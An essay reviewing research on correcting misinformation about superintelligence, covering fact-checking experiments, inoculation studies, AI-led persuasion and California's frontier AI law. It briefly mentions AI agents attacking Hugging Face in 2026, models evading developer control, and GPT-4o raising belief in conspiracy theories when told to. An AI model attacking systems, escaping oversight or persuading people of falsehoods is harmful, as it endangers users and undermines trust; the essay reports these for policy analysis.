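Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to find. Myers and colleagues combined 20 national surveys, with 23,635 respondents, and compared people's beliefs with how much Climate Matters material their local stations had recently used. People in areas with much more of it were slightly more certain that climate change was happening, by about 0.05 points on a nine-point scale. But the difference was no greater among people who follow the local forecast closely, and people in those areas were no more likely to remember seeing such reports. Both would be expected if the broadcasts had caused the difference. The broadcasts may still have helped a little, but the surveys are weak evidence that they did.

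Baum compares weather forecasters to AI researchers who don't work on general intelligence. Forecasters are experts on the next few days' weather, but reporters ask them about the climate decades ahead. Similarly, a reporter might ask someone who builds software to read X-rays about superintelligence, which is a related but different subject. The comparison explains well how a real expert can be confidently wrong. It fits less well in 2026, because several of the most prominent AI researchers now work for companies that openly aim at AGI or superintelligence, or have left them to warn the public. Journalists and legislators are probably better candidates for education than AI researchers.

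The comparison also gives little help with what to teach. Climate Matters could rely on a scientific consensus, but a course that taught legislators Bostrom's treacherous turn as established fact would spread a false belief. A course could safely cover what companies say they are building, what present systems have done in tests, and which questions are still open.

Legislators would also have to trust the teachers. Climate Matters had the backing of a university, two government agencies and the forecasters' professional society. AI companies know the most about the latest systems, but they want particular laws, as do the campaign groups that might offer a course instead.

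### Making false claims costly

Critics can still damage the reputation of a speaker who won't change his mind. Baum takes this idea from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who traced false claims in two American health care debates to the writer and politician Betsy McCaughey. In the 1990s, her claim that President Clinton's plan would stop people keeping their doctors won wide praise and a National Magazine Award. Her attacks on President Obama's plan some fifteen years later drew heavy criticism, which Baum thinks probably reduced the spread of her claims. But the precedent isn't encouraging, because the claim that Obama would set up "death panels" to deny care to the elderly still became central to the debate.

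Better evidence comes from an experiment before the American elections of November 2012. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) studied 1,169 state legislators from nine states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. They randomly divided the legislators into three groups. The first group received three letters between August and October. These reminded them that PolitiFact was active in their state, described how a bad rating could harm their reputations and chances of re-election, and included two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". The second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. This tested whether being watched was enough to change their behaviour. The third group received no letters.

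Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who made a claim that PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse, and those who made a claim that somebody questioned in a news article or blog. The second and third groups hardly differed, so the table combines them.

| Criticism before the election | Warned legislators | Other legislators | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
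| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The warnings seem to have halved the risk of criticism, but this result depends on about six people. Five of the warned legislators drew criticism, and about 11 would have at the other legislators' rate. The p-values are also one-sided, because Nyhan and Reifler tested only whether the letters reduced criticism, not whether they increased it. A two-sided test would roughly double the last figure to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

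Baum writes that the warned legislators were less likely to make false statements. This goes further than the experiment did, because Nyhan and Reifler measured how often other people criticised the legislators, and nobody checked most of what the legislators said. The warned legislators got as much news coverage as the others, so the letters apparently didn't silence them. But Nyhan and Reifler conceded that the warned legislators might have started making fewer specific claims.

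Ma (2023), in *Fact-checking as a deterrent?*, describes a later attempt to reproduce the result. Legislators received a similar warning around the time of President Trump's first impeachment, when local media had formed a new partnership with fact-checkers. The study found only "limited evidence" that the warning affected the accuracy of their Twitter posts.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested fact-checks rather than warnings about them. Working with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica, they followed 55 Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had said something incorrect the week before, and then one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter. Afterwards, the number of incorrect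 statements the ten politicians made fell by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks.

They did not make more correct statements, however. Some spoke less, and a larger share of what they did say was too vague to check. Mattozzi and colleagues thus observed the evasion that Nyhan and Reifler could only suspect. Speakers could easily evade fact-checkers in the same way on superintelligence. Someone who got into trouble for saying that nobody is trying to build it could say next time that no serious person expects it soon. That claim is nearly impossible to check, and it would leave listeners with much the same impression.

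The threat of a fact-check is also weaker for famous people. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies of fact-checks about abortion. People thought less of a politician after reading a correction of that politician's false claim, but only if they didn't already know the politician well. A correction could hurt an obscure state senator, but it probably wouldn't hurt the people who do most to shape opinion about superintelligence, such as presidents and best-selling authors.

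Some speakers benefit from criticism. Baum warns that a professional contrarian may enjoy it, and he cites advice to climate scientists not to debate full-time deniers, who are often better debaters despite having worse arguments. Attacking people who may be building superintelligence could make them less willing to listen to safety advice, and critics could get a reputation for wanting to restrict free speech. Baum therefore recommends using the strategy selectively.

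He mentions a gentler version, the Pro-Truth Pledge, whose signatories promise not to spread misinformation and to ask others to retract it. The pledge rewards accurate speakers as well as embarrassing inaccurate ones, and he writes that early evaluations give it at least anecdotal support.

If critics attack someone for taking a side on an unsettled claim about superintelligence, other experts may keep their own doubts to themselves, and the public will think experts agree more than they do. It is safer to reserve reputational punishment for false statements of fact, especially ones a speaker keeps repeating after seeing the evidence.

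### Pressure on companies

Companies also have reputations to protect with customers, investors, regulators and staff. Baum suggests creating demand for accuracy so that companies benefit from being accurate. He compares this to greenwashing, in which, for example, an oil company advertises the solar panels on its headquarters. The advertisement flatters the company, but it also spreads the message that climate change is real and that protecting the environment matters. The opposite is brownwashing, in which a company keeps quiet about its environmental work because its customers or investors would dislike it.

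An AI company could similarly exaggerate how responsible it is while accurately telling the public what it is trying to build, and to some extent this has happened. OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence presents the company as a responsible developer, but also makes plain that it is working towards superintelligence, which Steven Pinker's readers in 2018 would not have guessed. But greenwashing informs people only about the parts of its message that are true. If a company says that superintelligence is dangerous and that its own safety measures will be good enough, people who trust it may accept both claims, even though the second is at best an open question.

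Baum was more hopeful about employees. In 2018 thousands of people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Baum concluded that staff could change a company's behaviour even when that behaviour was profitable. However, Google dropped the promise in 2025. The protest also concerned a contract rather than a false claim, and employees may not notice when their company's public statements are misleading.

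Employees can counter misinformation by telling outsiders what they know. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote publicly that the company had been putting products ahead of safety. The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", had refused to sign the agreement. After the news came out, OpenAI released its former employees from the agreements.

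In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that the companies knew much more than the public about what their systems could do and how risky they were, and had little obligation to share what they knew. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid employees from criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

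This is closer to Baum's purpose than Project Maven was, because insiders are best placed to reveal a gap like ExxonMobil's between what a company knows and what it tells the public. But people who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to resign in protest, so a reporter who hears only from those who left will get a one-sided picture of what staff think. A former employee's account of what a test found is also better evidence than their forecast of human extinction, because resigning doesn't give anyone special knowledge of the future.

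### Pointing journalists towards open questions

Reporters often quote both sides to be fair. When the evidence clearly favours one side, this produces false balance, and readers wrongly conclude that the matter is unresolved. Baum gives smoking and global warming as examples. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of the articles they studied on global warming, from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that it is entirely natural.

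Baum would let journalists keep the two-sided format, but he wants them to use it for questions that really have two sides, such as whether nuclear power should help replace fossil fuels. A debate about nuclear power is as dramatic as one about whether the planet is warming, and people who follow it also learn that warming is real. For superintelligence, he suggests debates about how governments should regulate it or what values its designers should give it.

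The method works for global warming because the debate assumes something scientists have established. A debate about what values to give a superintelligence assumes that someone can build one and choose its values, and both claims are still open. Viewers new to the subject could easily conclude that experts had settled them. An editor could avoid this by picking a question that assumes less, such as "Should a company that says it is trying to build superintelligence have to prove that it can control it?" This question assumes only that some companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, which anyone can verify.

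False balance is also harder to identify when experts disagree. A programme misleads viewers if it pairs a guest who says companies are trying to build superintelligence with one who says they aren't. It is fair to pair guests who disagree about whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, though this doesn't tell viewers how many experts hold each view. A journalist who has learned about false balance from climate coverage may overcorrect and leave out whichever group seems to be the fringe, whether that is the doubters or the people who are worried.

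It may be possible to persuade editors to change their habits. In a 2014 field experiment reported in *Why do journalists fact-check?*, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler (2016) sent journalists messages about fact-checking. Messages that stressed its high status and its place in journalistic values led to more fact-checking coverage, while messages about audience demand were somewhat less successful. Example alone had not been enough in 2012, when PolitiFact's partners had no effect on how much fact-checking other newspapers in their states published. The experiment concerned how much journalists check facts, not which debates they stage, so it supports Baum's fourth strategy only indirectly. It suggests that campaigners who want better coverage should appeal to reporters' professional pride.

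Articles about superintelligence have often shown a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films. Baum suspects that this makes the subject easier to dismiss. Many people assume that humans control their tools and that machines rebel only in science fiction, so the picture gives them a reason to treat the article as fiction. He quotes one worried expert who says that people on every side are fed up with the image.

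This is plausible, but Baum offers it as a guess and cites no experiment on the pictures. They could also have the opposite effect, by alarming readers who would otherwise have skipped the article. Researchers could easily test this by giving randomly chosen readers the same article with either the robot or a photograph of a data centre, then asking whether they think the danger is real and what form it would take. The second question matters because a picture can raise concern and mislead at the same time. A humanoid robot suggests that a dangerous AI needs a body, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were software. Better Images of AI, a project started in 2021, offers editors free alternatives.

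### Legal duties

The American government sued the tobacco companies in 1999, in *United States v. Philip Morris*. In 2006 a federal court found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking and health, and in 2009 an appeals court upheld the main findings. The judge ordered the companies to publish corrections, but further appeals delayed these until late 2017, more than sixty years after research had linked smoking to cancer.

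Baum cites the case as his precedent for legal duties, but it is also his main reason to doubt that they will help. If the law is as slow with superintelligence, the technology will have changed completely before a court rules on what companies said about it. Courts would also struggle to decide which claims are false, since nobody can establish facts about a future technology as firmly as doctors established the effects of smoking. A superintelligence might also transform the world so much that present legal systems no longer matter. Baum concludes that legal requirements are less likely than his other strategies to play a significant role.

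One idea for stopping false claims about superintelligence is to punish them by law. Legislators have taken a narrower approach and regulated what companies say about their own systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It specifically includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

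The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, including forecasts that turn out to be wrong. This exemption removes much of Baum's second difficulty. A court doesn't have to decide whether superintelligence would be dangerous if it can compare what a company said about its model with the company's own test results. But the law applies only to developers, so it doesn't cover Pinker's sentence about missing AGI projects, Trump's "hoax" post or the paid TikTok videos. In most such cases, the First Amendment would stop American legislators from extending it.

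The same law may do more good by forcing companies to publish information than by punishing lies. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities, which meets part of the request in the 2024 letter.

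Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and New York passed a similar law in 2025 with a 72-hour deadline. These reports inform officials more than the public, because California exempts them from public records requests and its emergency office will publish only an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. To protect trade secrets or security, companies can also black out parts of the documents they publish. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help others do the same. But an anonymous yearly summary can't correct a false story about a particular incident while people are still talking about it.

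Published plans can also help by giving fact-checkers specific claims to check. A reporter can't disprove an executive's statement that the company takes safety seriously, but can ask whether the company ran a particular test that it publicly promised to run before each release. The Italian politicians avoided being fact-checked by becoming vague, and a duty to publish specific commitments makes that harder. But companies write the plans themselves, so the plans can also be vague unless regulators insist on detail.

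## Warning and correcting the listener

By the time California publishes its first yearly summary of AI incidents, many people will already believe false stories about some of them. Communicators can still correct those people, or warn others before they hear the stories. Psychologists have studied both methods for decades, using topics such as global warming, vaccines and invented news reports. Some of the advice Seth Baum drew from this research in 2018 is now out of date.

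### The warehouse fire

Baum's example of a fire blamed on chemicals comes from a classic experiment in which participants read short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report says a storage cupboard contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one says the cupboard was empty. Most participants remember the correction, but many still mention the paint or the gas when asked why there was so much smoke. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow ran an early version in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert extended it in 1994.

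The continued influence effect is the tendency of a false claim to shape people's reasoning after they have accepted its correction. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by 22 researchers (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, later learns that this was wrong, and still avoids the restaurant. Similarly, a voter who learns that companies are trying to build superintelligence might still feel that a law about it would be premature, because that feeling formed when she thought nobody was trying.

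One explanation is that people understand a story by building a mental model of what caused what. The correction takes the paint and gas out of the model, which leaves the fire without a cause. People would rather keep a false cause than have none. Johnson and Seifert tested this by giving some participants evidence of arson along with the correction. Those participants mentioned the paint and gas much less often.

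Other researchers emphasise how people retrieve memories. A question about smoke brings the paint to mind automatically, while remembering that someone withdrew the claim takes effort, so a tired or distracted person may remember only the paint. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* quotes Ecker and colleagues, who write that memory "does not work like a blackboard", because people lose access to outdated information only gradually. A related theory holds that people revise a belief when they have the old claim and the new one in mind together and notice the conflict.

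These explanations are compatible, and each suggests a remedy: offering a replacement cause, repeating the correction, and putting it right next to the false claim. But some participants may remember the correction and not believe it. When an investigator changes his story, it is reasonable to wonder which version is true. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that a corrector's perceived trustworthiness may matter more than perceived expertise. That would put AI companies at a disadvantage, however much they know about their own systems.

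### Can a correction make things worse?

Baum advised generally avoiding messages of the form "X is false", especially when the audience isn't paying much attention. He was worried about the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Processing "X is false" takes mental effort, and a listener who doesn't make that effort may remember only X. According to the research he cited, this effect was most pronounced among the elderly. He thought many prominent people in the superintelligence debate would have good enough memories to handle such corrections, since few of them were old, but he worried that they might be too busy to make the effort.

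Later research has made this much less of a concern. Lewandowsky and colleagues discuss three supposed kinds of backfire. Baum worried about the familiarity kind. Repeating a claim makes it more familiar, and familiar claims seem truer, but the correction usually outweighs this effect. Exhaustive attempts to produce a backfire through familiarity alone failed, and hearing a false claim for the first time in a correction did little damage. Another kind, overkill, supposedly happens when too many counterarguments put people off. The only direct test found that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally worked better.

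Worldview backfire is the best-known kind. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired. The handbook, which Reifler co-wrote, describes worries about worldview backfire as disproportionate. Backfires still happen occasionally, but nobody can reliably predict when.

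Baum's advice was reasonable given the studies he cited, but people who want to correct a false claim about superintelligence can now feel free to say that it is false. His other recommendation, refutational text, has held up better. It explains in detail why a claim is wrong and what is true instead, and a meta-analysis had found it the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions about science. People have to read it, so it suits classrooms and long articles better than a television interview.

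Corrections still have drawbacks, one of which is that they keep people talking about the false claim. A campaign that spends a month denying that AI companies invented the danger will have people discussing whether they did. If hardly anyone has heard a claim, Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend monitoring it and preparing a correction without publishing it. Once the claim is spreading widely, they recommend correcting it often. Since polls don't show how many people believe that no company is aiming at superintelligence, a campaigner should find out before buying advertisements to correct that belief.

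### A model correction

The handbook recommends a correction in four parts. State the fact first, if it is clear and simple enough to remember. Then warn that a false claim is coming and mention it once. Explain how it misleads, including why people found it believable. Finish with the fact again, together with an explanation that fills the gap the false claim leaves. Here is one for the claim that nobody is trying to build superintelligence:

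> Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which means AI much more capable than people at nearly everything. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposed limits on how smart superintelligence should become. You may hear the false claim that nobody is trying to build it. This is easy to believe because superintelligence doesn't exist, and some experts doubt that it ever will. But people often try to make things that don't exist, including things that turn out to be impossible. Many alchemists spent their lives trying to turn lead into gold, and none succeeded. Nobody knows whether the companies will succeed, but OpenAI and Meta have both said they want to build superintelligence.

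The correction is deliberately worded so that both people who think superintelligence is impossible and people who think it will kill everyone can accept every sentence. Adding that superintelligence would be dangerous would introduce an unsettled claim, and readers who disagreed with it would have a reason to reject the part that is plainly true.

The correction also doesn't explain why anyone makes the false claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that corrections work best when people are suspicious of the source of a false claim. Baum suggests explaining the motives of people who deny that AGI projects exist, and he cites Torres's theory that Steven Pinker dismisses superintelligence because it threatens his story of progress through science. But Torres's theory is a guess about one man's motives, and readers who share Pinker's optimism may feel the correction is aimed at them. The handbook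 advises against stigmatising groups for holding inaccurate beliefs.

Even a good correction wears off, so people have to repeat it. A correction may also change a belief without changing anything else. In the United States, people said they would still vote for their favourite politician after learning that most of his statements were false, though Australians' voting intentions did change. Someone who learns that OpenAI wants to build superintelligence may therefore be no more worried and no keener on regulation, which is disappointing only if the purpose was to win support.

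### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about a false claim and explaining why it is false before they come across it. The name comes from an analogy with vaccines that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. The communicator first warns listeners that someone may try to mislead them, which is supposed to motivate them to resist. The communicator then gives them a weakened dose of the false claim, such as a short version of it, and refutes it. When listeners later come across the full claim, they should recognise it and remember what is wrong with it.

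A teacher could warn students that they may hear that nobody is trying to build superintelligence, and then show them what the companies have said. Inoculation can also target a misleading technique instead of a particular claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to create the appearance of a scientific debate. They then became more resistant to the same technique in arguments about global warming.

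Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants, found that inoculation reduced belief in misinformation by 0.36. It increased both belief in true information and discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, by 0.20. The results varied widely between studies. For health misinformation, the improvement in discernment was only 0.06 and not statistically significant, based on only two studies.

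Most of those researchers measured the effect immediately. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. In one experiment, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Participants who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of how many scientists agree from 84% to 80%. Those who read an inoculation message before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so the message informed people as well as protected them. In another experiment, participants played Bad News, a game about spreading fake news, and then rated how reliable misleading posts were. The table shows the protective effect (d) in both experiments.

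| Time since inoculation | Text about global warming | Bad News game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8 or 9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | not significant |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. Short videos also worked for up to a month. People's memory of the inoculation predicted how long it lasted better than their motivation to resist did. Rereading the text after eight days improved people's memory of it, but their resistance at 29 days (0.48) was not significantly better than that of people who had read it once (0.28). Playing a second game didn't produce a significant effect at 29 days. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the game's benefit lasted three months if researchers kept testing the players, but was gone after two months if they didn't.

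A warning in January about false claims on superintelligence will have lost much of its force by the time an incident in July prompts those claims. It would be more practical to have the message ready and release it in the first hours of a burst of public attention, or to include it in a school course that returns to the subject several times.

### Does it make people doubt everything?

People who learn that the internet is full of tricks might become better at spotting them, or they might just believe less of what they read, including what is true. Average belief in false claims would fall in both cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study how people notice faint sounds, can distinguish these two effects.

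Suppose that every claim seems true to a listener to some degree, and that the listener accepts any claim that seems truer than some threshold. True claims seem truer on average, but the two kinds overlap. The theory draws them as two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Their centres are a distance d′ apart, at d′/2 for true claims and −d′/2 for false ones, and the threshold is at c. Let H be the share of true claims that the listener accepts and F the share of false ones. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, then:

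z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the equations gives a measure of discrimination, and adding them gives a measure of bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means that the listener is better at telling true claims from false ones. A positive c means a tendency to reject claims, and a negative c a tendency to accept them. Now suppose that after a training course, people accept fewer false claims and also fewer true ones:

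| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H, true claims accepted | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| F, false claims accepted | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | −0.524 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.14 | +0.14 |

d′ has not changed, so people are no better at telling true claims from false ones and have only raised their threshold for accepting a claim. A researcher who tested only false claims would miss this and report that belief in them had fallen by ten percentage points. If acceptance of true claims had stayed at 0.70 while acceptance of false ones fell to 0.30, d′ would have risen to 1.05, a real improvement.

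The raised threshold can do harm because most people hear more true claims than false ones. If nine in ten of the claims someone hears are true, the changes in the table reduce the share they judge correctly from 69% to 61%. Such a course on superintelligence might make people less likely to believe the false claim that nobody is trying to build it, but also less likely to believe an accurate report that AI agents had attacked a company.

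### The argument over Bad News

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier papers on the game Bad News and on Go Viral!, a similar game about Covid. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories.

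Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a measure of discrimination that doesn't assume the bell curves are equally wide, since they may not be. It is roughly the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, 96 players went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while their bias towards calling things false clearly increased. Go Viral! players improved from 0.86 to 0.89, but a control group that didn't play improved from 0.84 to 0.86. In the largest study, 13,564 Bad News players improved from 0.88 to 0.91. But the true headlines in that study had been widely reported, and players rated them as highly reliable before playing, so it was a poor test of whether the game helps people recognise true news.

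*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them more sceptical in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, called this a "direct rebuttal" of the earlier reanalysis. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also helped design Bad News, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

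Two months later, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reported a new experiment with 150 Indian participants. An earlier Indian study had found a fairly large improvement (d = 0.45), but all its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the later headlines may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave half their participants the sets in the opposite order. Discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and bias didn't change significantly either. They had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.30, so it could have missed a smaller one, and each test had only two true headlines.

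The two camps may disagree less about discrimination than it seems. Most of the improvements that Seabrooke and colleagues list from earlier Bad News experiments are below 0.2. An effect that small would usually go undetected in a study of 150 people but could still be clear across 37,000. If so, the game helps slightly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the gain is worth 15 minutes. But sample size doesn't explain why one reanalysis found a bias towards disbelief and the other didn't.

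Seabrooke and colleagues also suggest why the game might not help much. It teaches people to spot features of fake news, but reputable news sometimes has the same features. This matters for superintelligence because a sincere warning that everyone might die is bound to be emotional, whether or not it is correct. A course that teaches people to distrust emotional language would make them less likely to believe the warning, even though it gave them no evidence about the danger. Teaching people about particular false claims avoids this problem.

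### Reasons to want a claim to be false

People also judge claims by whether they fit what they already think. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, call this myside bias and treat it as a third factor, separate from discrimination between true and false claims and from a general tendency to accept or reject claims. Someone with a strong myside bias might be very sceptical of one side's claims about AI and very trusting of the other's.

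Baum describes two sources of motivated reasoning that could make people reject the idea of superintelligence. One is the assumption that humans control their tools. The other is self-worth, since it may be hard to feel capable and useful if computers will soon be better at everything. Some AI researchers may also want to protect their field's funding. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, for instance, warned that exaggerated claims would bring another "AI winter", in which investment dries up. Baum says motivated reasoning could also affect people who take superintelligence seriously, since someone who has spent a career on catastrophic risks, or has dreamed since childhood of building a superintelligence, would lose a lot if it turned out to be impossible or harmless.

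Baum's account of motivated reasoning is too broad, however. His first illustration is a person who refuses to believe that an object fell up to the ceiling. That refusal needn't come from a desire to believe otherwise. The person has seen thousands of objects fall down, so it is sensible to ask for strong evidence of an exception. Someone who has used tools all their life and never seen one take over is in a similar position when they first hear about superintelligence. They need evidence and arguments more than reassurance. A belief in human control also doesn't seem to stop many Americans from telling pollsters that they are worried about human survival.

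Baum recommends affirmation for people whose self-worth is at stake. In the experiments he cites, people who first recalled how they had lived up to their values became more open to threatening information. He suggests telling AI researchers that their work is impressive and important before explaining why superintelligence may be possible. Similarly, he suggests telling people who fear catastrophe that preventing it matters before explaining why superintelligence may not be such a large risk.

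This is polite, but the evidence that it changes beliefs is weak. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several research teams that had tested self-affirmation on political subjects, measuring outcomes that included factual beliefs and belief in conspiracy theories. The teams used different methods and consistently found little effect. Affirmation might work better for superintelligence, since fear of being outdone by a machine differs from political loyalty, but there is no strong reason to expect it.

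Baum also suggests keeping superintelligence from becoming a party issue. In 2018 he was encouraged that early American bills on AI had sponsors from both parties. Keeping the issue nonpartisan is harder after President Trump's "hoax" posts, but Republican voters are still divided enough that a correction from a Republican could reach many of them.

### Arguing with a machine

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments testing whether a conversation with an AI could change the minds of people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each of the roughly 2,200 American participants described the theory in their own words, explained what evidence had convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change participants' minds. A control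 group talked to the same AI about something unrelated.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 would typically have ended around 64. When the researchers asked again two months later, the effect had not faded. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The AI did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, which suggests that the conversations did not simply make people sceptical of everything.

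In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues changed the AI's instructions to find out what made the conversations effective. The effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without using facts and evidence. In a second follow-up, led by Esther Boissin, the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. These results support the idea that many believers will change their minds if someone answers the particular evidence that convinced them, which a leaflet cannot do and a human expert rarely has time for. The original researchers took part in both follow-ups, so replications by people with no stake in the method would provide stronger support.

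Conversation with an AI system could be a good way to correct false beliefs about superintelligence, because people hold them for very different reasons. One person may think nobody is building it because a professor said so, and another because their phone's assistant can't set an alarm properly. But the companies that make the best AI systems have an interest in what people believe about superintelligence, and they had no comparable interest in what people believe about the Moon landings. If OpenAI's model produces the claim that OpenAI takes safety seriously, that claim comes from an interested party, even if it sounds like a neutral expert's.

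The conversations can also strengthen false beliefs. In three experiments published in 2026, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory, and it raised people's belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. It misled people much less when told to use only accurate information. But a model that followed this instruction could still leave out facts about superintelligence that embarrass its maker.

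The method is therefore safest for claims that anyone can check, such as whether companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. A model instructed to change people's minds about an open question, such as whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, would be campaigning. If someone does use the method, an independent organisation should write the instructions, publish them along with the conversations, and run the same test on models from competing companies. It should also check whether each model corrects false claims that favour its maker as firmly as false claims that damage its maker's reputation.

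### Trying the methods on superintelligence

None of the experiments that support these methods measured beliefs about superintelligence. The continued influence research used invented stories, and the inoculation research dealt with global warming, Covid and general news. The AI conversations were about conspiracy theories.

Any of these methods would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the model correction, an inoculation message or something unrelated, and then have them judge a list of claims. To separate discernment from general doubt, and from favouring one side, the list would need four kinds of claim:

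| | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| True | Superintelligence does not exist yet. | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. |
| False | Nobody is trying to build superintelligence. | Scientists have proved that a superintelligence would resist being switched off. |

Open claims can't go on the list, because H and F have no meaning when nobody knows the right answer. The variety matters because a message may help people judge only one kind of claim. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that stressed accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements that favoured delaying action on the climate (d = 0.11), but no better at recognising those that favoured action. A message about superintelligence could easily have the same gap, whether or not its writers are worried about superintelligence.

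To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. They need to start with more if they want to survey everyone again a month later, because some people drop out. The results with Bad News show that the second measurement is worth the expense.

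## Telling the public what experts think when they disagree

The inoculation message about global warming also raised people's estimates of how many climate scientists agree. Some campaigns try to raise these estimates directly with a consensus message, which states how many experts agree on a point. The best-known one says that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Nobody can honestly say anything similar about the dangers of superintelligence, because AI researchers disagree about them. Communicators can still tell the public what the researchers think, but they can easily mislead people when they do.

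### The gateway belief model

Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed the gateway belief model in 2015 to explain how a consensus message works. The message first changes what people think experts believe. That changes their own beliefs and how worried they are, which may then change which policies they support. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because it is the easiest of these to correct, since even someone who can't judge a climate model can understand that 97 out of 100 climate scientists agree.

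Most tests of the model were American until Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Before the experiment, participants underestimated the level of agreement by about 12 percentage points on average. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to read the 97% message and others a control message. The table shows the difference between these groups in standard deviations (d).

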